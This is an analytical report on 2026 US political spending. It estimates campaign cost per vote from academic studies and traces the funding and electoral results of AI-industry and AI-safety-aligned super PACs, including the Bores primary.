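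Milyo's *Campaign Spending and Electoral Competition* (2013) applies all three sets of results to the 76 closest House races of 2012. Candidates in those races had, on average, about $4 million to $5 million supporting them, including money from outside groups. The table shows how an extra $1 million would have affected a candidate's results in a race without an incumbent. The last two columns are based on Milyo's assumption that 200,000 people vote.

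| Source of the estimate | Gain in vote share | Votes gained | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levitt | 0.15 points | 300 | $3,400 |
| Stratmann | 0.60 points | 1,200 | $840 |
| Gerber | 1.12 points | 2,240 | $450 |

Challengers had slightly less money behind them, so their votes were a little cheaper, at $380 on Gerber's estimate.

Two adjustments make these prices easier to compare with Neyman's. First, consumer prices have risen by roughly 40 per cent since 2012, which turns $450 into about $630. Second, Neyman's figures are for a one-vote change in the margin between two candidates, and winning a vote from the opponent changes the margin by two. In a two-candidate race, that halves the $630 to $315. The same adjustments turn Levitt's $3,400 into about $2,400. Neyman's $300 is therefore about the same as the lowest of the three studies' estimates, and his $700 is slightly above the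 middle one.

Milyo, a senior fellow at the libertarian Cato Institute, concludes that candidates' spending has modest to negligible effects. In earlier work, he studied House incumbents whose spending rose because of changes in committee power or campaign finance law, and found no net effect on their vote shares. But he warns that the three studies use old elections. If campaigns have become better at winning votes since then, his figures overstate the cost of a vote. He also counted each dollar spent by an outside group as equal to a dollar spent by a campaign, though he suspected that outside spending is less effective.

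### Experiments with voters

Popular candidates attract money, which makes it hard to tell whether spending wins votes. Campaigns can avoid this problem by choosing at random which voters to contact. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 such experiments and found that contact had an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. They then ran nine more experiments, mostly to test personal contact such as canvassing, and again found an average effect of zero.

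There were exceptions. Some campaigns changed people's minds months before an election, but Mother Jones, summarising the results, noted that the effect had worn off by Election Day. Working America, which canvasses voters at home, had more lasting success. Its early experiments identified which kinds of voter it could persuade, and those voters stayed persuadable until the election. Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that in one state, targeting them gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than the group's usual way of choosing whom to visit.

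An average effect of zero is weaker evidence against Neyman's estimate than it seems. Suppose a letter costs 50 cents to print and post, and changes the vote of one recipient in a thousand. The campaign then pays $500 per vote, which is between Neyman's two figures, but an effect of 0.1 percentage points is too small for most experiments to distinguish from zero. The experiments therefore rule out large effects more firmly than they rule out a cost of a few hundred dollars per vote.

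They also provide less evidence about television, which takes almost half of a typical congressional campaign's budget. Gerber and three colleagues (2011) randomised television advertising in a race for governor and tracked voters' opinions with surveys. The advertisements changed voters' opinions, but most of the effect faded within days and little remained after two weeks. Presidential candidates seem to know this, since Bird and Peress (2025) found in *Estimating the persuasive effects of advertising in presidential primary elections* that candidates ran most of their primary advertisements within two weeks of a state's vote and almost none more than eight weeks before it.

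### Television advertising in lower offices

Neighbouring counties in the same state sometimes belong to different television markets. Indiana County in Pennsylvania is in the Pittsburgh market, while Cambria County next door is in the Johnstown-Altoona market. Both are largely rural, and both gave Mitt Romney about 58 per cent of their votes in 2012. If a candidate advertises heavily in Pittsburgh but not in Johnstown, the difference between the two counties' results gives some idea of how much the advertisements affected the vote.

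Researchers have used such pairs, along with a broader comparison of all counties, to study more than 4,500 general-election races between 2000 and 2018. The effect of advertising was much larger in races that voters knew less about:

| Office | Gain in vote share from showing 100 more advertisements than the opponent |
|---|---|
| President | About 0.02 points |
| US Senate | 0.04 to 0.06 points |
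| Governor | 0.06 to 0.09 points |
| US House | 0.08 to 0.09 points |
| State attorney general | 0.19 to 0.26 points |
| State treasurer | 0.34 to 0.35 points |

Advertisements were more likely to tell voters something new about House candidates than about presidential candidates. Almost everyone has an opinion of the presidential candidates by the autumn, but nearly half of survey respondents could not say how liberal or conservative their House candidates were. Advertising had little or no effect on how many Democrats and Republicans voted, which suggests that it worked by changing voters' minds.

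These results imply that an additional vote costs about $365 in a presidential race, $200 in a Senate race and $125 in a governor's race. At $200 a vote, a $2 million advantage in advertising would win a Senate candidate 10,000 votes, enough to decide a few recent races. Neyman's figure of $300 a vote seems reasonable by comparison, and perhaps even cautious, though television advertising is poor value in Manhattan.

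The quality of an advertisement matters too. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns ran through the company Swayable in 2018 and 2020. The campaigns showed 617 advertisements to more than 500,000 people and asked them right afterwards how they would vote. On average, an advertisement raised support by 2.3 percentage points in the 2018 races for Congress and other lower offices, 1.2 points in similar races in 2020, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race.

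These gains should be much smaller in a real election, where viewers are distracted and have weeks to forget. Hewitt and colleagues estimate that effects are about 100 times larger in surveys than in the field. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* gives the same factor after correcting several smaller figures. At that ratio, an advertisement that gains 1.5 points in a survey would gain about 0.015 points when a campaign broadcasts it.

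The differences between advertisements matter more to a donor than the average effect. Advertisements were commonly 50 per cent more or less persuasive than average, and neither academic theories nor consultants' rules of thumb reliably predicted which would do best. Hewitt and colleagues' simulations suggest that a campaign should spend more than 10 per cent of its media budget on testing. Large super PACs gain most from testing because they can show the winning advertisement to millions of people. A dollar may therefore win more votes if it goes to a group that tests its advertisements than to one that relies on intuition.

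### Whether money goes further in primaries

In a general election, most voters choose their own party's candidate. In a primary, such as the one between the Democrats Bores and Lasher, party labels can't help voters choose, so campaigning should persuade more of them. Bird and Peress report that Kalla and Broockman found more consistently positive effects of campaign contact in primaries.

Bird and Peress's own study of presidential primaries from 2000 to 2016, which used surveys of more than 800,000 people, is less encouraging. To separate the effect of advertising from a candidate's popularity, they looked at people who saw advertisements meant for a neighbouring state that was about to vote. In an even two-candidate race, showing the average person ten more positive advertisements raised a candidate's vote share by 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points. Comparable estimates for presidential general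 elections range from 1.5 to 5.8 points, so advertising was no more effective in primaries and perhaps somewhat less.

Advertising probably has a larger effect in House primaries than in presidential ones, because reporters cover House primaries far less and voters know less about the candidates. The same reasons explain why advertising has more effect in House general elections than in presidential ones. However, none of these studies estimates the price per vote in a House primary. Neyman's assumption that primary votes are fairly cheap is plausible, but little direct evidence supports it.

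Bird and Peress also found that attacks hurt candidates who were high in the polls but usually helped those who were low. Voters who saw an attack on a minor candidate thought that candidate more likely to win, perhaps because rivals seemed to be taking the candidate seriously. This gives some support to Nathan Calvin's claim that Leading the Future's attacks helped Bores when he was polling in single digits. But the study looked at attacks on presidential candidates, and voters may draw a different conclusion when a super PAC attacks someone running for the House.

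### What happens when a race is flooded with money

Campaign spending has diminishing returns because the first advertisements introduce a candidate to people who have never heard of her, but after dozens more, most viewers have made up their minds or stopped paying attention. The three studies that Milyo used account for this by assuming that each doubling of a candidate's spending adds the same number of percentage points to her vote share. His figures imply that a doubling adds about 0.5 points on Levitt's estimate, 2.1 on Stratmann's and 4 on Gerber's.

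The table applies Gerber's estimate, the most favourable to spending, to a race with 90,000 voters, about the usual number in Bores's primary:

| Already spent for the candidate | Votes gained from another $1 million | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 3,600 | $280 |
| $5 million | 950 | $1,050 |
| $20 million | 255 | $3,900 |

By the end of the primary, Bores's campaign and the groups supporting him together had at least $20 million. At that level, another $3,500 would have won about one vote, compared with the five that Neyman expected in April. If that vote had come from a Lasher supporter, it would have narrowed the gap by two votes. The calculation is rough because it applies results from Senate general elections to a House primary and treats super PAC money as equal to the campaign's own.

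Other evidence also suggests diminishing returns. *Campaign Spending, Diminishing Marginal Returns, and Campaign Finance Restrictions in Judicial Elections* found that returns diminished in state high court elections between 1990 and 2004, though more slowly for challengers than for incumbents. In France, where the law caps candidates' spending, researchers have estimated that a vote in parliamentary elections costs only about €6.

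The main evidence against diminishing returns is the comparison of neighbouring counties. Running 100 more advertisements than the opponent gained nearly as many votes in races with heavy advertising as in races with little, except at very high levels of advertising. Heavy spending often achieved little because the two sides matched each other. If this is right, an extra $1 million for Bores would still have been useful, mainly by offsetting $1 million spent against him.

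Spending in New York's 12th district was probably too high for that finding to hold. Outside groups spent more than $36 million there, or about $400 for every person who usually votes in the primary. In the close House races of 2012, candidates and outside groups together spent a little over $40 per voter. A donor's money would have won more votes in a race that had attracted less attention.

### Early money and endorsements

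Because the effects of advertising fade so quickly, an early gift wins few votes if the campaign spends it on early advertising. The extra value Neyman assigned to early gifts must come from what the campaign can build with the money, such as a staff, or from what other people conclude when they see the gift.

Some evidence suggests that other people do respond to early gifts. *Unobserved Contributions and Political Influence* (Battaglini, Leone Sciabolazza and colleagues, 2024) cites Thomsen (2025), which shows that candidates seek early gifts from prominent donors because these make a campaign look viable. Such gifts matter most when other donors have few polls to go by. This supports Neyman's reasoning, but not his claim that an early dollar is worth 2 to 2.5 late ones.

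The link between money and endorsements is harder to interpret because each can lead to the other. Among 2010 Senate candidates, endorsements from some interest groups seem to have increased individual contributions. A candidate with both may therefore have raised the money because of the endorsements, or may have been a strong candidate who would have attracted both anyway.

### What a well-connected donor adds

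Battaglini and colleagues (revised April 2026) used the deaths of major donors to study how much those donors had helped candidates. They identified the 1,000 largest political donors in each election cycle, recorded 278 deaths among them, and followed the House candidates those donors had supported between 2008 and 2018. A donor's death has little to do with how well a candidate is doing, so a later fall in the candidate's results probably reflects the loss of the donor.

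Losing one major donor lowered a candidate's chance of election by about 2.8 percentage points. The effect was about ten times larger in tight races than in others. It also depended on the donor's prominence, and was almost four times larger for donors in the top quarter by total giving. It didn't depend on how much the donor had given the candidate directly.

The donors' networks seem to explain much of this. After a donor died, the candidate received a smaller share of contributions from other major donors, and interest groups spent about $8,700 less on advertisements supporting the candidate. The deaths of in-state donors who had never given to the candidate made no measurable difference. Battaglini and colleagues conclude that a direct gift is mainly a sign that the donor has a relationship with the candidate and uses it to bring in other people's money and support.

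One of their checks is unconvincing. They estimate that a death lowers the candidate's vote share by 0.3 percentage points, and argue that an $8,700 drop in advertising could account for this. In a district with 200,000 voters, that would mean 600 votes at about $15 each, far cheaper than any other American estimate here. They appear to have treated 13 broadcasts of an advertisement as if the average voter had seen it 13 times. The lost advertising can explain only a small part of the effect, so the rest must come from the loss of other kinds of help or from error in the estimate.

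The results also cover only candidates who reached a general election, and donors who typically gave tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars in a cycle and had often been giving for decades. An engineer who sends $3,500 to a candidate she has never met is not in that position, but she can do some of what those donors do by persuading colleagues to give or introducing the candidate to people who might. Neyman's public appeals may have helped Bores more than his own $7,000 did, by persuading others to give.

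## The super PACs on both sides and who paid for them

The AI super PACs of 2026 borrowed their strategy from the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 crypto companies and their investors paid for a super PAC called Fairshake, which spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a California congresswoman running for the Senate. She finished third in the March primary and missed the general election. The advertisements attacked her honesty and did not discuss crypto. Their more important audience was other politicians, who could see that the industry might spend heavily against anyone it considered hostile.

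*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how Fairshake built up a very large fund, used it to punish candidates who favoured regulation it opposed, and supported allies and possible allies in both parties.

Fairshake may not have caused Porter's defeat. Adam Schiff led the polls, and his campaign spent heavily on advertisements that raised the profile of Steve Garvey, the Republican who took the second spot on the November ballot. But the strategy can work even if the attack changed few votes. A legislator cannot tell how much the $10 million mattered, and she may decide not to sponsor a bill rather than risk similar spending against her.

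Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Fortune (2026) that the AI groups on both sides are also sending signals to politicians. Leading the Future wants legislators to expect an attack if they push for AI regulation without the industry's input, while Public First wants them to expect help.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future, the largest industry-aligned network, started in August 2025. Zac Moffatt, a Republican strategist, runs it with Josh Vlasto, a former Democratic Senate aide who also advised Fairshake. The main super PAC passes money to two others: Think Big, which supports Democratic candidates, and American Mission, which supports Republicans.

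The split lets the network run ads with opposite messages. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes a Think Big ad that praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA". An American Mission ad called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior".

The network says it wants a single federal standard for AI, which Vlasto described to CNBC as a "broad, national, consistent framework." He denied that the network opposes state laws, citing its support for New York's RAISE Act. But it backed only the modified version of the act, and it still spent about $8 million against Bores.

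Almost all the money came from two sources. Citation Needed, a project that tracks corporate money in elections, put the three super PACs' combined fundraising at $75.8 million in July 2026. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, by Gage's count, though some reports attribute the $50 million to their venture capital firm. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million. All other donors, including Perplexity and Joe Lonsdale, together gave about 1 per cent of the total.

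The network has announced larger sums than these. In April it said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. Some of the difference may be in Build American AI, its 501(c)(4), and some may be pledges. In February Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported that the network planned to spend $125 million during the year. By July it had spent $24.7 million on federal candidates.

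About a third of that $24.7 million was spent against Bores. At $8 million per target, everything the three super PACs had raised would have paid for nine such attacks, and Congress has 535 voting members. The threat is therefore strongest when only a few legislators push for regulation, because each is a likely target. If fifty did, the super PACs could not afford to attack most of them at that level of spending.

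The Leading the Future network kept a large unspent fund, which can still frighten people. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reported that Leading the Future held $31.5 million at the end of June, after moving $20 million to its two affiliates. Gage found that the network finished the election with more than $20 million and said it was preparing for 2028.

### Brockman's second $25 million

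Leading the Future said that the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. In February 2026 it told the *New York Times* that the second $25 million would arrive by the end of March. The money did not arrive by then or in the following quarter (Stan 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). In June Brockman told OpenAI's staff in a Slack message that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". The public learned of this only when the *Times* obtained the message at the end of September.

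Brockman wrote that he felt terrible that the super PAC kept reflecting on OpenAI and distracting people there. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) attributes his decision partly to an internal revolt. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that on 1 June the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, previewed a blog post on the subject for employees. The published version stated that no outside political group spoke for OpenAI.

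Staff pressure is a plausible reason, but probably not the only one. The payment was already two months late when Kwon showed employees the post. In May, Brockman had told an interviewer that he disagreed with some of the group's spending decisions. The group was also becoming a liability for candidates. In September, about a hundred Democratic campaign workers urged their party's leaders to refuse its money, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026).

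Brockman did not say that he had changed his mind about AI regulation. According to Mission Local's figures, he and his wife had also given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump.

If OpenAI's employees helped change Brockman's mind, they achieved far more by doing so than by donating to the other side. Two of them gave a combined $205,000 to Guardrails Alliance, and the gift Brockman withheld was about 120 times as large.

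### Meta and the groups close to the White House

Meta runs its own committees and has concentrated on the states. It put $45 million into the American Technology Excellence Project, which opposes state AI bills, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). It then committed $65 million to two more super PACs, Forge the Future for Republicans and Making Our Tomorrow for Democrats. It also started a committee for California's state races. A donor who supports a state legislator because of an AI bill may therefore face opposing spending from Meta even if Leading the Future stays out of the race.

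David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, backs Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4). As of April, the group planned to score lawmakers on their support for the president's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to support and oppose. Leading the Future uses a different test, so a Republican who favours light AI rules but resists the White House could do well by its standard and badly by Innovation Council Action's.

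Gage also lists Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative pro-AI group that spent about $2 million on three Republican Senate candidates. It spent the most, about $1 million, on Mike Rogers in Michigan.

### Public First and Anthropic's money

The Public First network started a few months after Leading the Future, to counter it. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), is at its centre and has three affiliated super PACs. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, leads Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats. Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, leads Defending Our Values PAC, which supports Republicans. The third, Public First PAC, collects money for both.

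Anthropic gave the nonprofit Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. It barred the group from spending the money on elections. Public First Action had other money for elections, and in the second quarter it sent nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which was then spending heavily to support Bores.

The condition probably matters less than it seems, because Anthropic's money for policy education can free other donors' money for elections, just as a foundation's grant can free money for lobbying. The company can truthfully say that its $40 million bought no campaign advertisements, but there might have been fewer without it.

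Anthropic may not be the network's main funder, although Citation Needed describes it that way. At the end of June Public First Action claimed to have raised $80 million, and Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then. If the claim is accurate, three-quarters of the money came from donors whom the nonprofit has not named, and Anthropic's share was at most 40 per cent even after its second gift.

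By July the network had spent $15.6 million supporting Democrats and $4.7 million supporting Republicans. The Democratic total was larger because about $13 million went to the Bores race. In other races, the network had spent more on Republicans than on Democrats. That spending included about $250,000 supporting Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and about $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat.

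Supporting both parties makes sense for a group that wants a federal law, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Leading the Future told Curi that anyone serious about safety should be building a broad coalition, and by then it had supported more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans. The two networks want different laws, but they court many of the same kinds of politicians.

### The groups that punish candidates for industry support

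Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together want candidates to fear the AI industry's support. If voters learn to distrust anyone who benefits from AI money, a $2 million advertising campaign from Leading the Future will hurt the candidate it is meant to help, and careful politicians will ask the super PAC not to support them.

Guardrails Alliance had raised $11.7 million by October between its super PAC and its 501(c)(4). Its donors include employees of AI companies, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. It opposed five candidates in the general election. Two were Republicans whom Leading the Future was supporting, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. Another was a Democrat, Representative Jimmy Gomez of Los Angeles.

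Some Democrats told the group that attacking members of their own party could help elect Republicans who are less willing to regulate AI. Its director, Shaunna Thomas, views the election as a test of whether candidates who take industry money and oppose real regulation lose, and whether people see the money as a main reason for their defeat. The second part is hard to establish because losing candidates usually have several problems.

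Tomorrow Together raises money from Democratic Party donors. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, leads it with Karthik Ganapathy. All six of its targets were Republicans, among them Senators Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas. The group is an easy choice for donors who want Democrats to win, but those who expect to need Republican votes for an AI law may want to consider whether these attacks would make those votes harder to get.

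Two smaller super PACs also got involved in Bores's race. You Can Push Back belongs to Chris Larsen, who co-founded the crypto company Ripple. Ripple had been one of Fairshake's largest donors, so Larsen knew Fairshake's strategy from his company's involvement. DREAM NYC depended on donations from employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street.

### Where individual donors counted

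Individuals had the most influence in the smallest groups. Daniel Ziegler of Anthropic gave DREAM NYC $790,000, and Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI gave it $200,000. Their combined gifts equalled about 60 per cent of what the group had spent by 11 June. A $5,000 gift from an engineer would have equalled 0.3 per cent of that spending.

Public First PAC raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave more than $2 million. Five Anthropic employees, including Jan Leike, gave a combined $2.2 million. Kate Woolverton, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, gave $250,000.

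Public First PAC sent $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC that quarter, and the nonprofit sent nearly $10 million, so named individuals provided about a quarter of the combined total.

Few of these donors have ordinary professional incomes. The five Anthropic employees gave an average of $440,000, which is more than most engineers earn in a year. According to Transformer, AI companies often pay employees in the high hundreds of thousands of dollars and occasionally several million. The people who gave Bores or Scott Wiener $7,000 or less better represent donors with more usual incomes.

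The table below gives a rough breakdown of the money raised on the safety-aligned side. It combines sums from different dates in 2026 and leaves out Tomorrow Together and DREAM NYC's smaller donors:

| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Public First Action's unnamed donors | $60 million | 50% |
| Anthropic, as a company | $40 million | 33% |
| Guardrails Alliance's donors outside OpenAI | $11.5 million | 10% |
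| Chris Larsen and Dario Amodei | $4.5 million | 4% |
| AI company employees' large gifts to super PACs | $3.6 million | 3% |
| AI company employees' capped gifts to Bores, Wiener and Manny Rutinel | $1 million | 1% |

The first row is based on Public First Action's own claim, and it could include executives and researchers who are also counted in lower rows. Larsen's part is a pledge of about $3.5 million. But the last row would still be very small even if these figures were far off.

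Industry-aligned funding totals $185.8 million, combining Meta's $110 million with the $75.8 million that Leading the Future's super PACs raised. Of that total, 59 per cent came from Meta, 27 per cent from Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm, and 13 per cent from the Brockmans. All other donors together gave less than half of 1 per cent. People of ordinary means therefore provided very little of the money on either side, though some researchers gave enough to matter on the safety side.

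Lists that group donors by employer can hide how much of the money came from one person. In June 2026 Transformer listed $12.6 million in donations from OpenAI employees, of which $12.5 million was a single gift from Brockman.

The donors Curi interviewed were mainly worried that industry money would silence candidates. One was Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and belongs to New York's effective altruism community. He said he did not want a repeat of 2024, when crypto money had an outsized influence on candidates' positions. Leading the Future's early threats prompted him to give to the other side. He has donated to Democrats and Republicans who seem open to taking AI risks seriously and are well placed to pass regulation.

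### Why the published totals differ

News reports give very different totals for AI money in 2026, mostly because they count different things:

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $27.9 million | Industry-aligned super PACs' independent expenditures in federal races, up to 6 November |
| $44.4 million | The same for safety-aligned super PACs, including the populist ones |
| $72.3 million | The two figures above added together |
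| $48 million | Safety-aligned groups' and individual donors' spending, as Curi reported on 14 October |
| $50.7 million | The Leading the Future and Public First networks' spending in primaries |
| $110 million | Meta's $45 million and $65 million for its own committees |
| More than $180 million | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups, including Anthropic's |

The $48 million figure is three weeks older than the $44.4 million figure but larger because it includes researchers' direct gifts to candidates. Curi also lists Guardrails Alliance's $11.7 million as part of the $48 million, though that money was raised and not necessarily spent. The $48 million and $44.4 million overlap heavily, so adding them would double-count many of the same dollars.

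The $180 million figure comes from Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The watchdog treats Anthropic and OpenAI as parts of one industry trying to buy influence. Grouping them is reasonable for a study of corporate money in politics, but it makes the total a poor measure of how much the industry spent against AI regulation.

By these figures, the safety-aligned side raised less than the industry but spent more on federal races. Its super PACs made 61 per cent of the $72.3 million in independent expenditures recorded by Transformer's tracker, which follows a selected set of PACs in federal elections (*About This Tracker*). Leading the Future held back much of its money, and Meta's money went largely to state politics, which the tracker does not cover.

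The tracker also misses some spending or records it late. On 6 November it showed that Leading the Future's network had spent $3.2 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, while press reports put the sum at $4.8 million.

Super PACs had to file their post-election reports by 3 December, covering money raised and spent through 23 November. These reports are likely to reveal more about donors than about spending, because super PACs must disclose most last-minute independent expenditures within 24 hours but can wait until after the election to name the donors who funded them.

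## What the 2026 results say about the money

In the close races of November 2026, safety-aligned groups were on the winning side much more often than industry-aligned groups. Party probably explains most of the difference, because Democrats won almost everywhere and nearly all the candidates the industry-aligned groups supported in close races were Republicans.

### Results by network

Bloomberg counted ten winners among the 17 congressional candidates the Public First network supported. Gage names four of the network's winning Democrats: Manny Rutinel, Scott Wiener, Brian Poindexter in Ohio and Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania. Most of its Republicans lost, including Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer in Texas, Rhett Marques in Alabama and Scott Singer in Florida. Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska was the exception.

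Leading the Future backed the losing candidate in all three general-election races that Gage counts as competitive: Darline Graham in South Carolina, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. Its candidates won in safe seats and in Florida's 25th district, where Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat it backed, beat Singer, who had the safety-aligned network's support.

According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), the network spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million on Graham, the most the network spent on any competitive race.

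The candidates whom the two populist groups opposed all lost. Tomorrow Together opposed six, and Guardrails Alliance opposed five in the general election. Both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so ten people lost in total, nine of them Republicans.

Whether some of this spending succeeded depends on which election is counted. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent $509,000 on Buckhout in her primary and Public First spent $960,000 on Marques in his. Both candidates won those primaries, which the money was meant to influence, but lost in November, so a tally of November results would count them as failures.

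### How safe seats raise a win rate

A super PAC can raise its win rate cheaply by supporting candidates who are almost certain to win. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), Molly White, who runs Citation Needed, shows how this worked for Fairshake, the crypto super PAC. A spokesman told an industry newsletter that Fairshake had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or 92 per cent. White's own count, which differs slightly, separates the races by how close they were:

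| Type of race | Fairshake's side won | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was a clear or likely favourite | 74 of 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 10 of 18 | 56% |
| All races | 84 of 92 | 91% |

About half of the $154.5 million that Fairshake spent supported candidates who lost. Easy wins can cost very little. White's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026) found that crypto groups made nearly identical purchases of about $150,000 in each of 26 seats. At that price, ten more easy wins would cost $1.5 million. Such spending may still earn a legislator's goodwill, but it is unlikely to change who holds the seat.

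White also combined crypto and AI money. In the 12 competitive races with a result by 4 November, the side these super PACs supported lost nine. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. More than $64 million of that $74.7 million was crypto spending on Husted's race in Ohio. Without that race, they would have spent more on the winning side than on the losing side, so the combined total is a poor guide to how AI money did.

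White's race-by-race figures allow a separate count for AI money. Some of these sums went to primaries or runoffs:

| Race | AI super PAC money | Alignment | Party it helped | Successful in November? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million for Graham | Industry | Republican | No |
| Michigan Senate | $1 million for Mike Rogers | Industry | Republican | No |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins | Industry | Republican | No |
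| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for Buckhout | Industry | Republican | No |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson | Industry | Republican | No |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall | Industry | Republican | No |
| Alabama 2nd | $960,000 for Marques | Safety | Republican | No |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Ricketts | Safety | Republican | Yes |
| North Carolina 1st | $612,000 against Buckhout | Safety | Democratic | Yes |
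| Colorado 8th | $1.6 million for Rutinel or against his opponent | Safety | Democratic | Yes |

None of the roughly $6.7 million that industry-aligned groups spent on these races succeeded in November, while about 70 per cent of the safety-aligned money did. But the results split just as sharply by party, with money that helped Republicans succeeding in one case out of eight and money that helped Democrats succeeding in both. All the industry-aligned money in the table supported Republicans, so these races cannot show whether industry support or party affiliation hurt those candidates.

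The Republicans whom Public First backed are more informative because they had safety-aligned support without the advantage of being Democrats. Of the five whom Gage names, only Ricketts won. Public First's money may have narrowed the other four candidates' defeats, but it was not enough to overcome a bad year for their party.

White's method has a weakness too. For general elections, she counts a race as competitive if the Cook Political Report, which rates races, called it a toss-up or said it leaned to one party (White, *Election results*). The ratings date from 20 October for the Senate and 23 October for the House (Citation Needed, *Elections*). If a super PAC's summer advertising had already turned a close race into a comfortable one, White would count it as an easy win and give the super PAC no credit.

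Contested general-election races had also received only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending by late October, according to an analysis by Sledge summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The Bores primary alone received $21.3 million.

### The Democratic wave

*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that, the day after the election, Democrats were on course for as many as 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats, by some measures their best result since Watergate. They flipped more than 40 House seats. Gage warns that it is therefore hard to separate the effect of the populist groups' money from that of the Democratic wave.

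The populist groups' perfect record was not very surprising in such a year. Suppose each of the nine Republicans they opposed had an 85 per cent chance of losing without any AI money. If the results were independent, all nine would lose about 23 per cent of the time. The actual chance was higher because a national swing hurts every Republican at once.

The groups could also see the wave coming. Dayen (2026) found in *PAC Spending Reveals* that by mid-September Republican groups were already spending in seats that should have been almost automatic wins for them, so anyone choosing targets then had a good idea of which Republicans were in trouble.

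The defeat of the tenth target, the Los Angeles Democrat Jimmy Gomez, is harder to explain this way. It is the best single piece of evidence that the populist groups' spending worked, but one race is not enough to separate the effect of that spending from his opponent's appeal or local discontent with him.

Primaries offer another test of the wave explanation, since a Democratic wave gives neither candidate an advantage in a contest between two Democrats. White found that crypto groups spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and runoffs, and that 64 per cent of it supported winners. In the four competitive general elections that Fairshake entered, only 19 per cent of its money supported winners. The wave explanation predicts this lower success rate in contests between the parties.

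AI groups also did well in primaries, but mostly in races their candidates were likely to win. By July, 26 candidates supported by Leading the Future had been through their primaries, and 25 had won, by CNBC's count. Adam Kovacevich told Rogelberg that AI super PACs usually support incumbents, who nearly always beat challengers.

### Data centres and the exit polls

Voters voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. These votes are good evidence of hostility to data centres because no candidate or party was on the ballot alongside the question. But they took place where opponents had already organised, and they do not show that people chose a member of Congress for the same reason.

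Democrats thought the subject would help them. They ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 federal and governors' races, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). *The AI backlash needs a plan* (Newton, 2026) points to Texas, where Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centres. *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026) suggests that the issue influenced a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey. However, Democrats also won many places where data centres were a minor issue.

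Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) used a broader test. Newsweek had rated every member of Congress from AI sceptic to AI booster, and 13 of the first 15 House Republicans to lose were boosters. That number means little without the share of boosters among the Republicans who kept their seats. Newsweek also found that the parties differed much more on data centres than on AI safety or regulation, so members' ratings on data centres partly reflect their party.

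Polls seem to conflict on how much AI mattered because their questions differed. In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. In a pre-election *New York Times*/Siena poll, fewer than 0.5 per cent of respondents named AI or data centres when asked an open-ended question about the most important issue, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*.

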